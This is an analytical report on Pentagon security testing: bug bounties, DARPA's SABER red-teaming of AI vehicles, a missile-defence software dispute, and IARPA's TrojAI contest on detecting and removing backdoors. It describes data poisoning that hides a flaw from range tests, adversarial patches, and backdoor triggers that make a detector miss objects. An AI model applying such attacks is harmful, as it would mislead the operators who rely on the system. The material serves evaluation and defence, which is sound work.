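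The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026), the programme's newsletter, lists 59,698 "vulnerabilities" from 5,749 researchers since the launch. This seems to be the number of reports, since only 33,086 (about 55%) were actionable. In Hack U.S. the share was 54%. In Hack the Pentagon, only 12% of reports were valid and unique, but the two measures probably differ in how they treat duplicates.

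The Cyber Crime Center's *2025 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, lists weapons systems among the things the programme helps to protect. It may well protect them indirectly, but the most common flaws in the April newsletter were ordinary web software flaws, such as pages that reveal information they shouldn't and faulty login checks. The centre's researcher of the month found an unprotected connection that gave out usernames and scrambled passwords, including those of administrators. An enemy could use a flaw like that to reach a network that stores a drone's footage or weights. But the flaw is in the network, so fixing it would not help the detector find trucks on snow.

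### File transfers, a fighter's data box and a satellite

The Pentagon uses a smaller group of researchers for more sensitive targets. The U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon* describes two contracts, one with HackerOne for public websites and one with Synack, a security company, for internal systems. Only researchers whom Synack has thoroughly vetted can join the events for internal systems, and they sign nondisclosure agreements.

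The first of these, which ended in February 2017, targeted a system that moves emails, documents and images between networks, including classified ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the hackers got in "within hours". One participant thought parts of the system well designed and others "quite weak". The hackers worked on a simulated version of the network. The Defense Digital Service later advised owners to avoid this arrangement, but it was probably the only one the owner of a system that handles classified files would accept.

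The test that came closest to targeting a weapon took place in a Las Vegas hotel suite in August 2019. Joseph Marks of the *Washington Post* watched part of it and described it in *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet* (2019). Synack brought seven vetted hackers, and the Air Force supplied several Trusted Aircraft Information Download Stations, boxes costing about $20,000 each that collect data from an F-15's cameras and sensors in flight. Over two days the hackers attacked the boxes with malicious software, pliers and screwdrivers, and took five boxes apart. They found flaws that could have shut the device down completely.

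The same group had tested the system the previous November without touching it. The Air Force had tried to fix the flaws they reported, but some were still there when they came back. Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, said they got in through "the back doors they already knew were open". The Defense Digital Service had never before run a second bounty on the same system, so the public record doesn't show how often repairs fail elsewhere.

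Access to the hardware let the hackers act as an enemy who had infiltrated a supplier, and advise on flaws in how the box was built. Roper later said that how they got in surprised him. According to RallyPoint's *How hackers breached an Air Force system*, the hackers had used ports and functions that manufacturers had left active, often without knowing that the parts they bought had them. An enemy who recovered a crashed drone could look for the same ports and functions.

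Press coverage made the test sound bigger than it was. The National Interest's *How to Kill an F-15 Eagle in Battle* reported that the hackers "gained access to an F-15 fighter", but they had only a set of boxes on a hotel table. Nobody tried to reach the aircraft's flight controls, its weapons or any program that interprets what its cameras record. The box that failed is the kind of equipment that would feed data to a detector like the drone's, so its failure is a warning about that data.

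Roper wanted to go further and let vetted hackers attack a whole aircraft and the ground controls of a working military satellite. The satellite plan became a contest called Hack-A-Sat. According to Temple University's *At next year's Defcon conference the US Air Force to allow hackers* (2019), the winner would try to take over the satellite or its ground station and turn its camera towards the moon. Intelligence Community News reported in May 2020 that the event had moved online. Because a contest like this rewards one spectacular success, it is better suited to showing that an attack is possible than to listing flaws to repair.

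### What a count measures

DARPA held its first bounty from July to October 2020, on experimental processors it had designed to block common ways of attacking hardware through software. DARPA's *FETT* page reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on more than 980 of these processors and found ten valid flaws. MeriTalk's *DARPA Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering Bug Bounty Program Highlights Security Successes* reports that seven were critical and three were high in severity. DARPA deployed and checked three fixes during the event, and in 2021 it released the evaluation platform and tools to the public.

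Keith Rebello, who managed the programme, took the low number of flaws as evidence that the new defences worked. Carter had taken a high number as evidence that Hack the Pentagon worked. Both readings are reasonable, but Carter was judging whether the hackers were useful, and Rebello whether the processors were strong. The count alone cannot settle either question, because ten flaws could come from a strong system or from hackers who barely tried.

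DARPA's figure is more informative than most because it comes with the hours worked, about 1,300 for each flaw the researchers found. The published results of Hack the Pentagon don't include hours, but the first report came after 13 minutes, which suggests that some of the flaws were easy to find.

Duplicate reports could give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same system independently. Team A finds 30 flaws and Team B finds 20, and 10 of them are the same. Team B found a third of Team A's flaws, so it probably found about a third of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 60. Between them the teams have found 40, so about 20 are left. If Team A had also found 19 of Team B's 20 flaws, the estimated total would be about 32, and only about one flaw would remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. For flaws, the estimate tends to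 be too low, because some are hard for everybody to find.

In Hack the Pentagon, 1,051 reports failed to qualify, and the fact sheet doesn't separate the duplicates from the reports that were wrong. If most were duplicates, the hackers had probably found nearly everything that people with their skills could find, but if most were wrong, the websites might have had many more flaws.

The number of flaws a bounty finds also depends on what it pays for. At about $630 a flaw, a hacker earns more from many quick finds than from one that takes a month. Tramèr and colleagues had to devise a separate attack for each of the AI defences they broke, which is closer to a month's work. An owner could encourage such work by offering a much larger reward for one specific failure, as the guide's advice about nightmare scenarios suggests.

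### Bounties for chatbots

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates the Pentagon's work on AI, opened the department's first AI bounty, on bias, to the public from 29 January to 27 February 2024. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), the bounty was meant to find "unknown areas of risk" in large language models, beginning with open-source chatbots, and participants were asked to show how bias might matter in military uses. MeriTalk (2024) reported that a second exercise would follow soon. The results do not appear to be public.

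Much more is known about an exercise that the CDAO announced in January 2025. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, had more than 200 people test three well-known language models on two medical tasks: summarising a clinician's notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The testers wrote prompts based on fictional patients and produced over 800 findings. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'*, a spokesperson said that the findings included demographic bias, but declined to name the models or give much more detail.

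The exercise, which the CDAO called crowdsourced, included clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military's own health system who had volunteered after an announcement. They were independent of the companies that made the models, and they knew what a dangerous clinical summary would look like, which a freelance hacker might not. But because they were Pentagon insiders, the exercise is weak evidence about what independent critics would find.

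The 800 findings are also hard to interpret. A flaw in a website is usually discrete. Another person can reproduce it by following the hacker's steps, an engineer can change the faulty code, and the hacker can try again. A language model may answer the same question differently when it is repeated, and two doctors may disagree about whether an answer is biased. If ten clinicians phrase the same question in ten ways and all get a poor reply, that could count as one weakness or ten. Retraining the model to correct one reply can change others.

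The CDAO described the findings as "potential vulnerabilities and biases", which suggests that nobody had confirmed all of them. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* describes the main product as benchmark data for judging future models and their suppliers. This is a reasonable use for findings that nobody can easily patch. But fixed tests have a poor record of predicting how well a system will withstand deliberate attacks. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had scored well on lists of old attacks. A benchmark may suit a medical chatbot, whose users mostly want it to work, better than a detector that an enemy wants to fool.

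### What a bounty on the drone's detector would need

A bounty on the drone would have the same problem. Even a strongly defended image classifier fails on a sizeable share of altered pictures, so a hunter who could query the drone's detector might submit thousands of frames in which it misses a truck. An owner who paid for each frame would soon run out of money and would learn little from the later ones. The owner would have to pay for conditions in which the detector fails, such as trucks on snow, and ask for evidence that it does worse there than usual.

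Suppose a detector normally misses 10% of trucks, and a bounty hunter shows that it missed 8 of 20 trucks filmed on snow. If snow made no difference, a result at least that bad would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 tries. That would be convincing if the hunter had named the condition beforehand. But a hunter who tried hundreds of conditions and reported only the worst would sometimes get such a result by luck, so the owner should repeat the test on new footage before paying. The 20 trucks would also have to come from separate scenes, not successive frames of one video.

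No publicly known Pentagon bounty has worked like this, or tested any model that identifies targets or interprets a weapon's sensors. The Defense Digital Service's list of things a bounty can test includes websites, networks, applications, hardware and building controls, but not trained models. On its form, owners enter web addresses and the number of lines of code. A bounty on a detector may have taken place in secret, since owners can also choose a "classified" bounty on the form, and the guide describes most bounties, but not all, as unclassified. Ownership is another obstacle, because some companies own the software in Air Force systems and, Roper told Marks, won't let the service open it to outside testers. A company that supplied the drone's model could refuse in the same way.

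Vetted outsiders quickly broke into the file-transfer system and the F-15's data box, so the software and hardware around a military AI model probably have ordinary security flaws too. An enemy could use those flaws to steal the model's weights or tamper with its data. The bounties don't show how easily an enemy could fool the model itself with paint or a printed pattern. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to test that, but with cleared staff instead of a crowd.

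The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had planned to widen its bounties. It set up one that would run for a year instead of a few weeks, starting with the Defense Digital Service's websites, and said it would extend this to its other systems "and beyond". But in 2025 almost all of the service's staff resigned under pressure from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* (2025). The Cyber Crime Center has since taken over Hack the Pentagon and requested funding for the 2028 fiscal year, which begins in October 2027. The disclosure programme, which pays no rewards, is still running and received 4,456 new reports in 2025.

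## What have cleared outsiders found in classified systems?

Unlike the hackers in the Pentagon's known bounties, cleared outsiders could in principle examine the drone's detector itself, including its weights, but little is public about what they have found in similar systems. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER. There is a fuller record of an older case, in which two groups of reviewers in the late 1990s examined missile-defence software that had to tell a warhead from decoys. People were still arguing over the reviewers' work in 2005.

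### How SABER attacks a vehicle

Bastian told bidders for SABER in March 2025 that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. The Pentagon already tested the cybersecurity of its systems in stages, ending with a mock enemy attack. For AI it had no testing ground, no adequate tools, no tested procedures and no rules for certifying a team. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he said that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine different attacks. An enemy might, for instance, break into a network, copy the detector's weights and use them to design a pattern for the roof of a truck.

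According to DARPA's call for bids, the programme has two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small rotary-wing drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which gives DARPA a baseline. In the other three, it adds tools that contractors built for the programme.

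The red team is allowed to use printed patterns, radio interference, hacking or tampering with training data, as long as the attack works through the AI. It may hack into a vehicle to copy the AI's weights or alter them so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the exercises focused on AI, but an enemy would not follow it, so the exercises will probably understate what an enemy could do to the vehicle as a whole.

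In one of DARPA's examples, an attacker corrupts some of the stored pictures that engineers use for retraining, so that the drone's detector does badly in one kind of environment but still does well on the test range. An owner who tested the detector only on the range would miss the flaw. DARPA told bidders that it would test this kind of data poisoning, but it did not guarantee that the vehicle's owners would train on whatever the red team planted.

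DARPA will also judge attacks partly by how they affect the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle. Okdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* describes a demonstration of four driverless vehicles from RACER, a DARPA programme for fast off-road driving. The vehicles sent an operator a cropped image of each thing they detected, and the operator decided whether to fire. An operator can reject a false target but never sees an image of a truck that the model missed, and so may be a weak safeguard against that kind of error. One bidder assumed that RACER would supply SABER's ground vehicles, and DARPA's reply did not correct this.

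### Measuring what secrecy is worth

SABER's trials at the four levels of access could show how much secrecy protects a military vehicle. In its call for bids, DARPA said the red team would get no passwords, weights or planted way in. Nineteen days later, it told bidders that the team would get different amounts of information about the target. Both statements can be true if the team starts with a general description and then receives, or steals, more.

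The comparison may still be hard to interpret, because a week allows only a limited number of runs. Suppose the drones complete 8 of 20 missions when the red team has the weights and 12 of 20 when it can only query the model. Even if access made no difference and every mission had an even chance of success, a gap at least that big would appear about a quarter of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that secrecy helps.

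The red team will also improve with practice during the exercise. If it had black-box access in the third month and white-box access in the ninth, nobody could tell whether better results came from seeing the weights or from practice. DARPA can avoid this by mixing the levels of access within each experiment. It has said it will try different levels in each exercise, but its public documents don't give the order.

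### What the score rewards

DARPA will measure the red team's progress with a single score:

*R* = 1 / (*a*·*P* + *b*·*T* + *c*·*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so 1 means the attack did nothing and 0 means it stopped the vehicle. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, and DARPA can change them to suit the exercise. The team's targets are a 10% rise over the baseline in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

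Suppose the three weights are equal and the team's first attack slows the vehicle by 10%, with time (*T*) and cost (*C*) both at 0.8. The score is 1 / 0.833, or 1.2. If the team then halves the time and cost, the score rises by 47% to 1.76 and beats the final target, even though the attack still slows the vehicle by only 10%. An attack that stopped the vehicle completely but took the maximum time and money would score 1.5 and miss the target.

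DARPA has good reason to count time and cost, since an attack that takes a month to prepare may be useless in a battle. But the score mostly measures how good the red team has become. Bastian's slides call its inverse, 1/*R*, a proxy for operational security risk, with lower values meaning a more dangerous attack. Judging how robust the drone is would require the value of *P* by itself, for each level of access.

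### Contracts but no public results

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but it awarded the first contracts about three months later. BAE Systems won $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company that builds on open-source code, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May and is developing physical attacks with a partner that specialises in autonomous systems.

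If the programme's 24 months began in February, the ground exercise would have started in June 2026, and at most two of its four experiments were due by early October. On that schedule, the drone exercise would start in March 2027. The operational risks therefore remain "largely unknown", as DARPA described them, at least to the public.

Some of SABER's results may never be published, because the programme is Secret. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists the Pentagon's office for operational testing, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency among SABER's partners. These partners could use classified results as easily as public ones. Readers without clearances may be told only in general terms whether the attacks worked, which would be hard to evaluate without knowing what the team had tried.

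### A warhead among decoys

A dispute over missile defence shows how much can depend on such details. In 1990 the Pentagon hired three companies to design competing kill vehicles, craft meant to intercept an enemy warhead above the atmosphere. An enemy can release decoys along with the warhead, so a kill vehicle needs software to tell them apart using its sensor data. Rockwell, one of the three, hired TRW to write that software, and Boeing took over the relevant part of Rockwell in 1996.

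GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, describes most of what happened. In September 1995 TRW hired an engineer, Nira Schwartz, who helped evaluate a planned addition to the software. The addition was supposed to extract extra features from the sensor's signals to help identify each object. In February 1996 Schwartz reported that it could not do this for various objects an enemy might deploy, and demanded that TRW tell Rockwell and the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March.

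In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. She accused TRW of hiding the problem so that officials would believe the addition met their requirements. She later extended the suit to the basic software and to TRW's reports on a June 1997 flight test.

That test sent Boeing's sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and decoys, without an interception. Officials described it as an early experiment, not a check that the sensor met its requirements. Afterwards the contractors called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent". They also claimed that TRW's software had told the warhead from the decoys when they ran it on the recorded signals.

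Their written reports, spread over several months, contained much contrary information. The sensor often detected targets where there were none. In December 1997 the contractors told officials that the software's confidence in its identifications was not always high, and that it had sharply raised one object's rank towards the end of the flight. In April 1998 they said their claim of success rested on about a third of the signals from the test. TRW had also cut down the software's reference data, the stored information it compares each object with, to match the signals TRW was analysing.

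Fox News' *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed* reported GAO's findings more bluntly. The contractors had analysed about 12 seconds of data out of more than 60. They had left out data from towards the end of the flight, when the software had begun to mistake a decoy for the warhead. Their share is about a fifth, not a third, so the two figures presumably measure it differently.

A developer may have a good reason to leave out data from a malfunctioning sensor, but choosing the data after seeing the results makes a test much weaker. If the drone's developer removed every frame recorded after the detector began to mistake a barn for a truck, the remaining frames would make the detector look reliable.

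### Two reviews that used the contractors' data

The Justice Department had to decide whether to join Schwartz's lawsuit, so it asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to examine her claims. Two groups studied the software during that investigation.

Nichols Research, a company that already helped the project office oversee the kill-vehicle contracts, ran the basic software against simulated warheads and decoys. It reported that the software met Boeing's requirements in nearly all cases but said the simulated threat was fairly simple. Nichols had also given the software perfect knowledge of the features each object would display. It had planned to use the real signals from the 1997 flight but did not, citing limited resources.

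One of the investigators doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the missile-defence office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing group of scientists from federally funded research centres, which exist to give the government independent advice. Given two months, the scientists checked the mathematics and engineering behind the software and ran its most important modules on data from the flight. They found some weaknesses but judged the software well designed, and their results were essentially the same as TRW's. They predicted that the software would work in a future interception if the enemy's objects behaved as expected.

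However, the team did not process the raw flight data or build its own reference data. It ran TRW's software on signals the contractors had selected, against reference data TRW had already cut down to fit, so it was likely to agree with TRW whether or not the selection was fair. GAO concluded that neither review had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight.

A member of the team defended the approach by saying that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with raw data or using inappropriate reference data. This is a reasonable argument that the team did what the office asked, but a weaker argument that the software worked, because the choice of data was the part of the claim that most needed an independent check. The Skipjack panel had also relied heavily on the developer's evidence, but the panel acknowledged that limit in its report.

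The reviews gave Schwartz's original complaint little support. Nichols tested the planned addition on several simulated signals and found that it generally worked. The Phase One team tried it on one simulated and one real signal. Both groups concluded that it could feasibly provide extra information about an object, but neither could say whether it would make the software better at finding the warhead.

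In March 1999 the Justice Department decided not to join the lawsuit. It relied mainly on the two scientific reports but also considered advice from two Army legal offices. One of the offices had recommended against joining, but when GAO asked why, officials there remembered very little about the case and had hardly any documents.

### GAO's verdict and its analyst's objection

GAO published two reports in early 2002, one on the allegations and one on the results and limitations of the flight test. In the first, it concluded that the contractors had disclosed the test's key results and limitations to the project office. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, GAO found no fraud. The Pentagon and the contractors called the report irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a kill vehicle from another company, Raytheon.

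Ghosroy (2005), the lead technical analyst on GAO's team, gave a very different account in a letter to Howard Berman, one of the two members of Congress who had requested the investigation. He wrote that Berman had asked whether TRW or anyone else had falsified or covered up test data, and that GAO changed the question to whether the contractors had disclosed the key results. He accused a GAO lawyer of steering the change and of keeping the team from answering Berman's question about the independence of the Phase One scientists. He also wrote that the team had found evidence of false statements, and that the sensor's failure was serious enough to invalidate the test.

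GAO's report relied partly on conversations in late August 1997, in which the contractors supposedly told officials about all the problems. GAO acknowledged that nobody could produce a document recording those conversations. Ghosroy thought the meeting had probably never happened, noting that the contractors did not remember it and that on one of the suggested dates the official who described it had been meeting the criminal investigators instead.

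Ghosroy's letter gives only his side, and he wrote it more than three years after the report, which he had agreed to publish despite his objections. By his account, GAO's inspector general looked into the complaints and found only minor problems, chiefly that GAO had not formally told Berman about the change of question. A retired GAO official then approved the inspector general's work. Ghosroy considered both reviews too narrow because they examined procedure and not the science.

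Even if the August meeting never took place, GAO could still point to the written disclosures of December 1997 and April 1998. The shift from asking whether the software worked to asking what the contractor had disclosed matters more. Lawyers had good reason to ask about disclosure, because under the False Claims Act it is hard to accuse a contractor of deceiving the government about a problem it has reported. But officials can know all about a test's weaknesses and still have software that mistakes a decoy for a warhead. GAO answered the question about disclosure, and nobody with the necessary access publicly settled whether the software worked.

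Ghosroy counted 12 more flight tests by late 2005 and said none had checked in realistic conditions whether the system could pick out the warhead. If he was right, the Pentagon's reply that it had switched to a different design was not very reassuring.

GAO complained that the missile-defence office's process for releasing documents had significantly slowed its work. It asked for key documents, including Nichols's evaluations, on 14 September 2000 and received them on 9 January 2001. An academic without GAO's backing would presumably have waited longer or never received them. GAO published the limits of the two reviews in 2002, three years after the Justice Department had relied on those reviews.

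### Who can get in

The Phase One team was an existing group that worked on missile defence. The missile-defence office chose its members for this review because they knew the system. This is efficient, and perhaps unavoidable with a two-month deadline, but it narrows the range of people who examine the system. SABER's rules also narrow that range, for organisations as well as individuals.

The lead company on a SABER bid had to be American and have at least three US citizens in key management posts who already held Secret clearances, as well as enough cleared technical staff. It also had to show that it could get secure premises and an approved computer system for Secret work within 90 days of winning a contract. One bidder told DARPA that approval of a new secure facility can take more than six months. DARPA also said the lead company must be able to store Secret data before the award,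 which in practice ruled out companies new to classified work.

Even the guide to what SABER classifies was controlled unclassified information. An organisation had to request it within 19 days of the announcement and send in an assessment of its own cybersecurity. A university laboratory new to defence work would have had to do both before learning which parts of its research it might need to keep secret.

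Attending is also difficult for somebody who teaches, because key technical staff had to plan for eight week-long experiments, four near Seattle and four at West Point, New York. But DARPA expected that contractors could do "a good amount" of the research between events without classified material, so a US citizen without a clearance might contribute that way.

These rules would have excluded Biham and colleagues, the group in Israel that attacked Skipjack, and an intelligence agency might reasonably have hesitated to show them a secret cipher. The harm from keeping such people out is hard to measure, because nobody records the flaws they would have found.

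Cleared testing is also expensive. The three SABER contracts with published values total about $12.6 million, enough for 16 to 50 bug bounties at the prices the Defense Digital Service quoted. The comparison is rough, since the contracts cover two years and pay for new tools and a sustained attempt to fool the AI on a military vehicle in the field.

### Reviewers who depend on the client

The missile-defence office considered whether the federally funded centres were independent. It reasoned that the government had set them up to give objective advice, and that their contracts and federal purchasing rules required them to do so. The centres were more independent of TRW than Nichols was of the project office. But they had been advising the missile-defence programme since 1988, and the programme chose them, set their deadline and defined their task. GAO described the officials' reasoning in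 its letter to Congress but did not judge whether it was good enough.

An adviser in this position can produce a biased result without being dishonest. The scientists could correctly answer every question the office asked and leave out the most awkward one because the office hadn't asked it. An employee whom TRW had fired did ask it, but she had a financial interest in the answer, so the office could discount her even though it had a strong interest of its own.

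SABER has a clear advantage over the 1990s reviews. DARPA will score its red team by the damage it does, which gives the team a strong incentive to look for flaws, whereas the Phase One scientists were checking someone else's claim of success. SABER's team also chooses its own attacks and has to make them work outdoors, so the vehicle's developer has less control over what evidence the testers see.

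The testers still depend on the government in other ways. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems both sell to the Pentagon and may hope to sell it AI of their own. They might gladly expose flaws in a rival's product, but they have less reason to show that such systems are unsafe in general. The vehicles come from existing research projects, some of them DARPA's, so the agency pays for the attacks and for at least some of the targets. It also decides what the contractors may publish. The government team carrying out the attacks may include federally funded research centres, the same kind of institution that reviewed TRW's software.

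An owner could reduce these problems without declassifying a design. For the drone's detector, reviewers would need the original footage, including the frames the developer discarded, and permission to film their own. An office that does not manage the drone project could choose the reviewers and write their instructions. The reviewers could also publish a short statement of what they had not checked. If the reviewers of TRW's software had stated publicly that they had not processed the raw data, an enemy would have learned almost nothing about how to build a better decoy, but everyone else would have had reason not to treat the review as proof.

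## Can outsiders help without seeing the fielded system?

A security clearance lets a few people examine a secret system. An owner who wants many more testers can keep the system secret but publish the problem, along with stand-ins that outsiders can attack, repair and discuss freely. Two US research agencies have run large programmes like this. IARPA's TrojAI looked for backdoors in trained models, and DARPA's GARD developed defences against deceptive inputs. Results from stand-ins help the drone's owner only if they also hold for the detector in use.

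### How TrojAI ran its contest

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe a contest that began in 2020. It imagined a buyer who receives a finished model from a contractor or a public website, cannot check how the supplier trained it, and has to decide whether to trust it. The Pentagon would be in much the same position with a detector that a contractor had trained. Each round worked like this:

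1. NIST and its partners trained a set of models for one task and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models for research teams to learn from and withheld the rest.
3. Each team wrote a detector, a program that examines a model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor.
4. The team packed its program into a single file and uploaded it. NIST ran it on the withheld models, on a machine with no internet connection.
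5. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again roughly every 12 hours.

NIST didn't give teams copies of the withheld models, because teams might have found the backdoors by hand instead of building a tool to find them automatically. It also withheld a second set, the holdout, to check whether teams had gradually tuned their programs to the first.

Over the programme, the organisers built 19,264 models for tasks that ranged from recognising images to spotting malware. The smallest had a few layers and the largest had 9 billion weights. In the early rounds, the models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the trigger was often a coloured polygon. Some later triggers worked only on one kind of sign or only in one part of the picture, and others were colour filters over the whole image.

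Two rounds used object detectors, the same general kind of model the drone uses. One type of trigger made the detector stop drawing a box around an object. In an example picture, the model finds every zebra in a group except the one with a patch on it. An enemy could use a backdoor like that to hide a truck.

The organisers also had to avoid planting backdoors by accident. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two signs can look as if it has a backdoor, and so can a good model that is vulnerable to adversarial examples. They therefore tried to make every model accurate and reasonably robust, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

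### Finding a backdoor

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights, such as their average and spread in each layer, without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that pushes the model towards one particular answer. If a suspiciously small change works on many inputs, the model probably has a backdoor.

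The table gives scores for some of the rounds. A score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A dash means Reese and colleagues list no score for that method in that round.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | – | 0.91 |
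| August 2022 | Object detection | – | 0.96 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | – | 1.00 |

For object detectors, trigger inversion was clearly better than weight analysis, which also took more than 34 hours in the 2023 round. Weight analysis tends to work less well as models grow, because a large network has more room to hide small changes. But trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, so it can work poorly if several triggers lead to the same answer or if the trigger looks like an ordinary part of the scene.

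The perfect score for language models came from a withheld set of only 12 models. Researchers later tried the four best detectors on 12 backdoored models that NIST had left out of the round because their triggers worked less reliably. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, detectors lost little accuracy on models with unreliable triggers, so the problem doesn't affect every task.

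Even a good score can mislead a buyer, because about half of the contest's models had backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which is roughly what a score of 0.96 implies. If half of the models have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one in a hundred does, about one alarm in twelve is correct. Nobody knows what proportion of military models have backdoors, but it is presumably much lower than half.

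If an alarm is correct, the owner would also want to know what the trigger looks like, so that operators could watch for it. In a separate competition in 2024, researchers from the TrojAI evaluation team rebuilt triggers as pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. They recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time but an elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

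### Detectors that learned the contest

A detector overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of features that all backdoors share. For a secret system, overfitting matters more than the headline scores, because the owner would use the detector on a model that the detector's designers had never seen.

To test this, the organisers took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran them on each other's models. One team's detectors for the third round did well on the second but failed on the fourth. Another team's did well on the fourth but poorly on the second and third. These rounds all involved the same broad task, so detectors could transfer even less well to an aerial-imagery model trained on a contractor's private footage.

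In the fourth round, three early versions of one team's detector overfitted, doing very well on the published models and poorly on the withheld ones. The next version did worse on the published models but better on the withheld ones, and met the round's target. If the team had tested only on the published models, it would have preferred one of the weaker early versions.

Reese and colleagues report that detectors coped well with changes in network architecture and source data but were "extremely sensitive" to how fast a model had learned, the number of passes through its training data, its accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. All of these vary between contractors, and a buyer may not know them. Teams got better at reusing their methods, which the organisers encouraged by publishing fewer models, in some later rounds just one clean and one backdoored. Moving a method from images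 to text still took a lot of work.

### Removing a backdoor

In its last year the contest also asked teams to repair models, since throwing away an expensive one is wasteful. The organisers scored repairs with a measure they called fidelity:

fidelity = (*S* − *S*′) / *S* × (*A*′ / *A*)

*S* is how often the trigger works before the repair, and *S*′ is how often it works after. *A* and *A*′ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. If a repair cuts a trigger's success from 80% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. For a clean model the first factor is set at 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the fidelity.

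On image classifiers, a method that adjusts the network's internal signals as each picture comes in scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). But it learned to do this from 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few buyers would have such a collection. Simply deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52.

The best published score for language models was also 0.52, which is even less impressive than it looks. The leaderboard's averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would average about 0.43, with full marks on those 9 and none on the other 12. After the best repair, the triggers still worked about 66% of the time.

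Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. A repair can make a backdoor less reliable, but the owner cannot be sure it is gone. This is a practical reason to prevent backdoors during training, in addition to the theoretical reason that inspectors may be unable to detect some of them at all.

### Who turned up

IARPA paid several teams to take part, but anyone could download the published models, and teams without a contract could enter the leaderboard. Reese and colleagues write that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved", but also that researchers around the world used the data to develop new methods.

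They don't explain the shortfall, though some rules may have put people off. A team had to name a contact at an institution, which would exclude many independent hackers. It also had to turn research code into software that ran unattended on someone else's machine. Finding out why a program had crashed could take several rounds of uploading and waiting. A security researcher can test a public website with much less preparation.

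The contest's thousands of classifiers for made-up traffic signs were also a less attractive target than Skipjack, a famous secret cipher, even if finding the classifiers' flaws might matter more.

The outsiders who did take part were useful partly because they differed from one another. When the evaluators combined detectors from several teams, the results were better than when they combined detectors from a single team, an advantage that an owner who hired only the top team would have lost.

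### GARD's open toolkit

DARPA started GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, in 2019. At the launch, DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected models only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was supposed to produce broader defences and better ways of testing them. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that it had made the testing tools public. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four:

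- Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that researchers had begun outside the programme.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors.
- A set of "test dummies", defences that Google researchers knew to be broken and published so that others could practise finding out why.

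Tramèr and colleagues had found that AI researchers often tested their own defences badly, and the dummies address this weakness. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said the programme was "taking a page from cryptography", which had found that technology improves when people are free to attack it.

The comparison holds only in part, because GARD published methods of attack and defence but no military model. Those methods can still help secret work, as public study of DES helped the Skipjack panel. A cleared team could test the drone's detector with GARD's tools.

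In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, Draper gave another reason for openness. He imagined a city where many of the cars drive themselves. The cars are privately owned, but protecting the country includes protecting them, and DARPA can reach their makers only by giving the tools away. This is a good argument for publishing the toolkit, but not a weapon's design.

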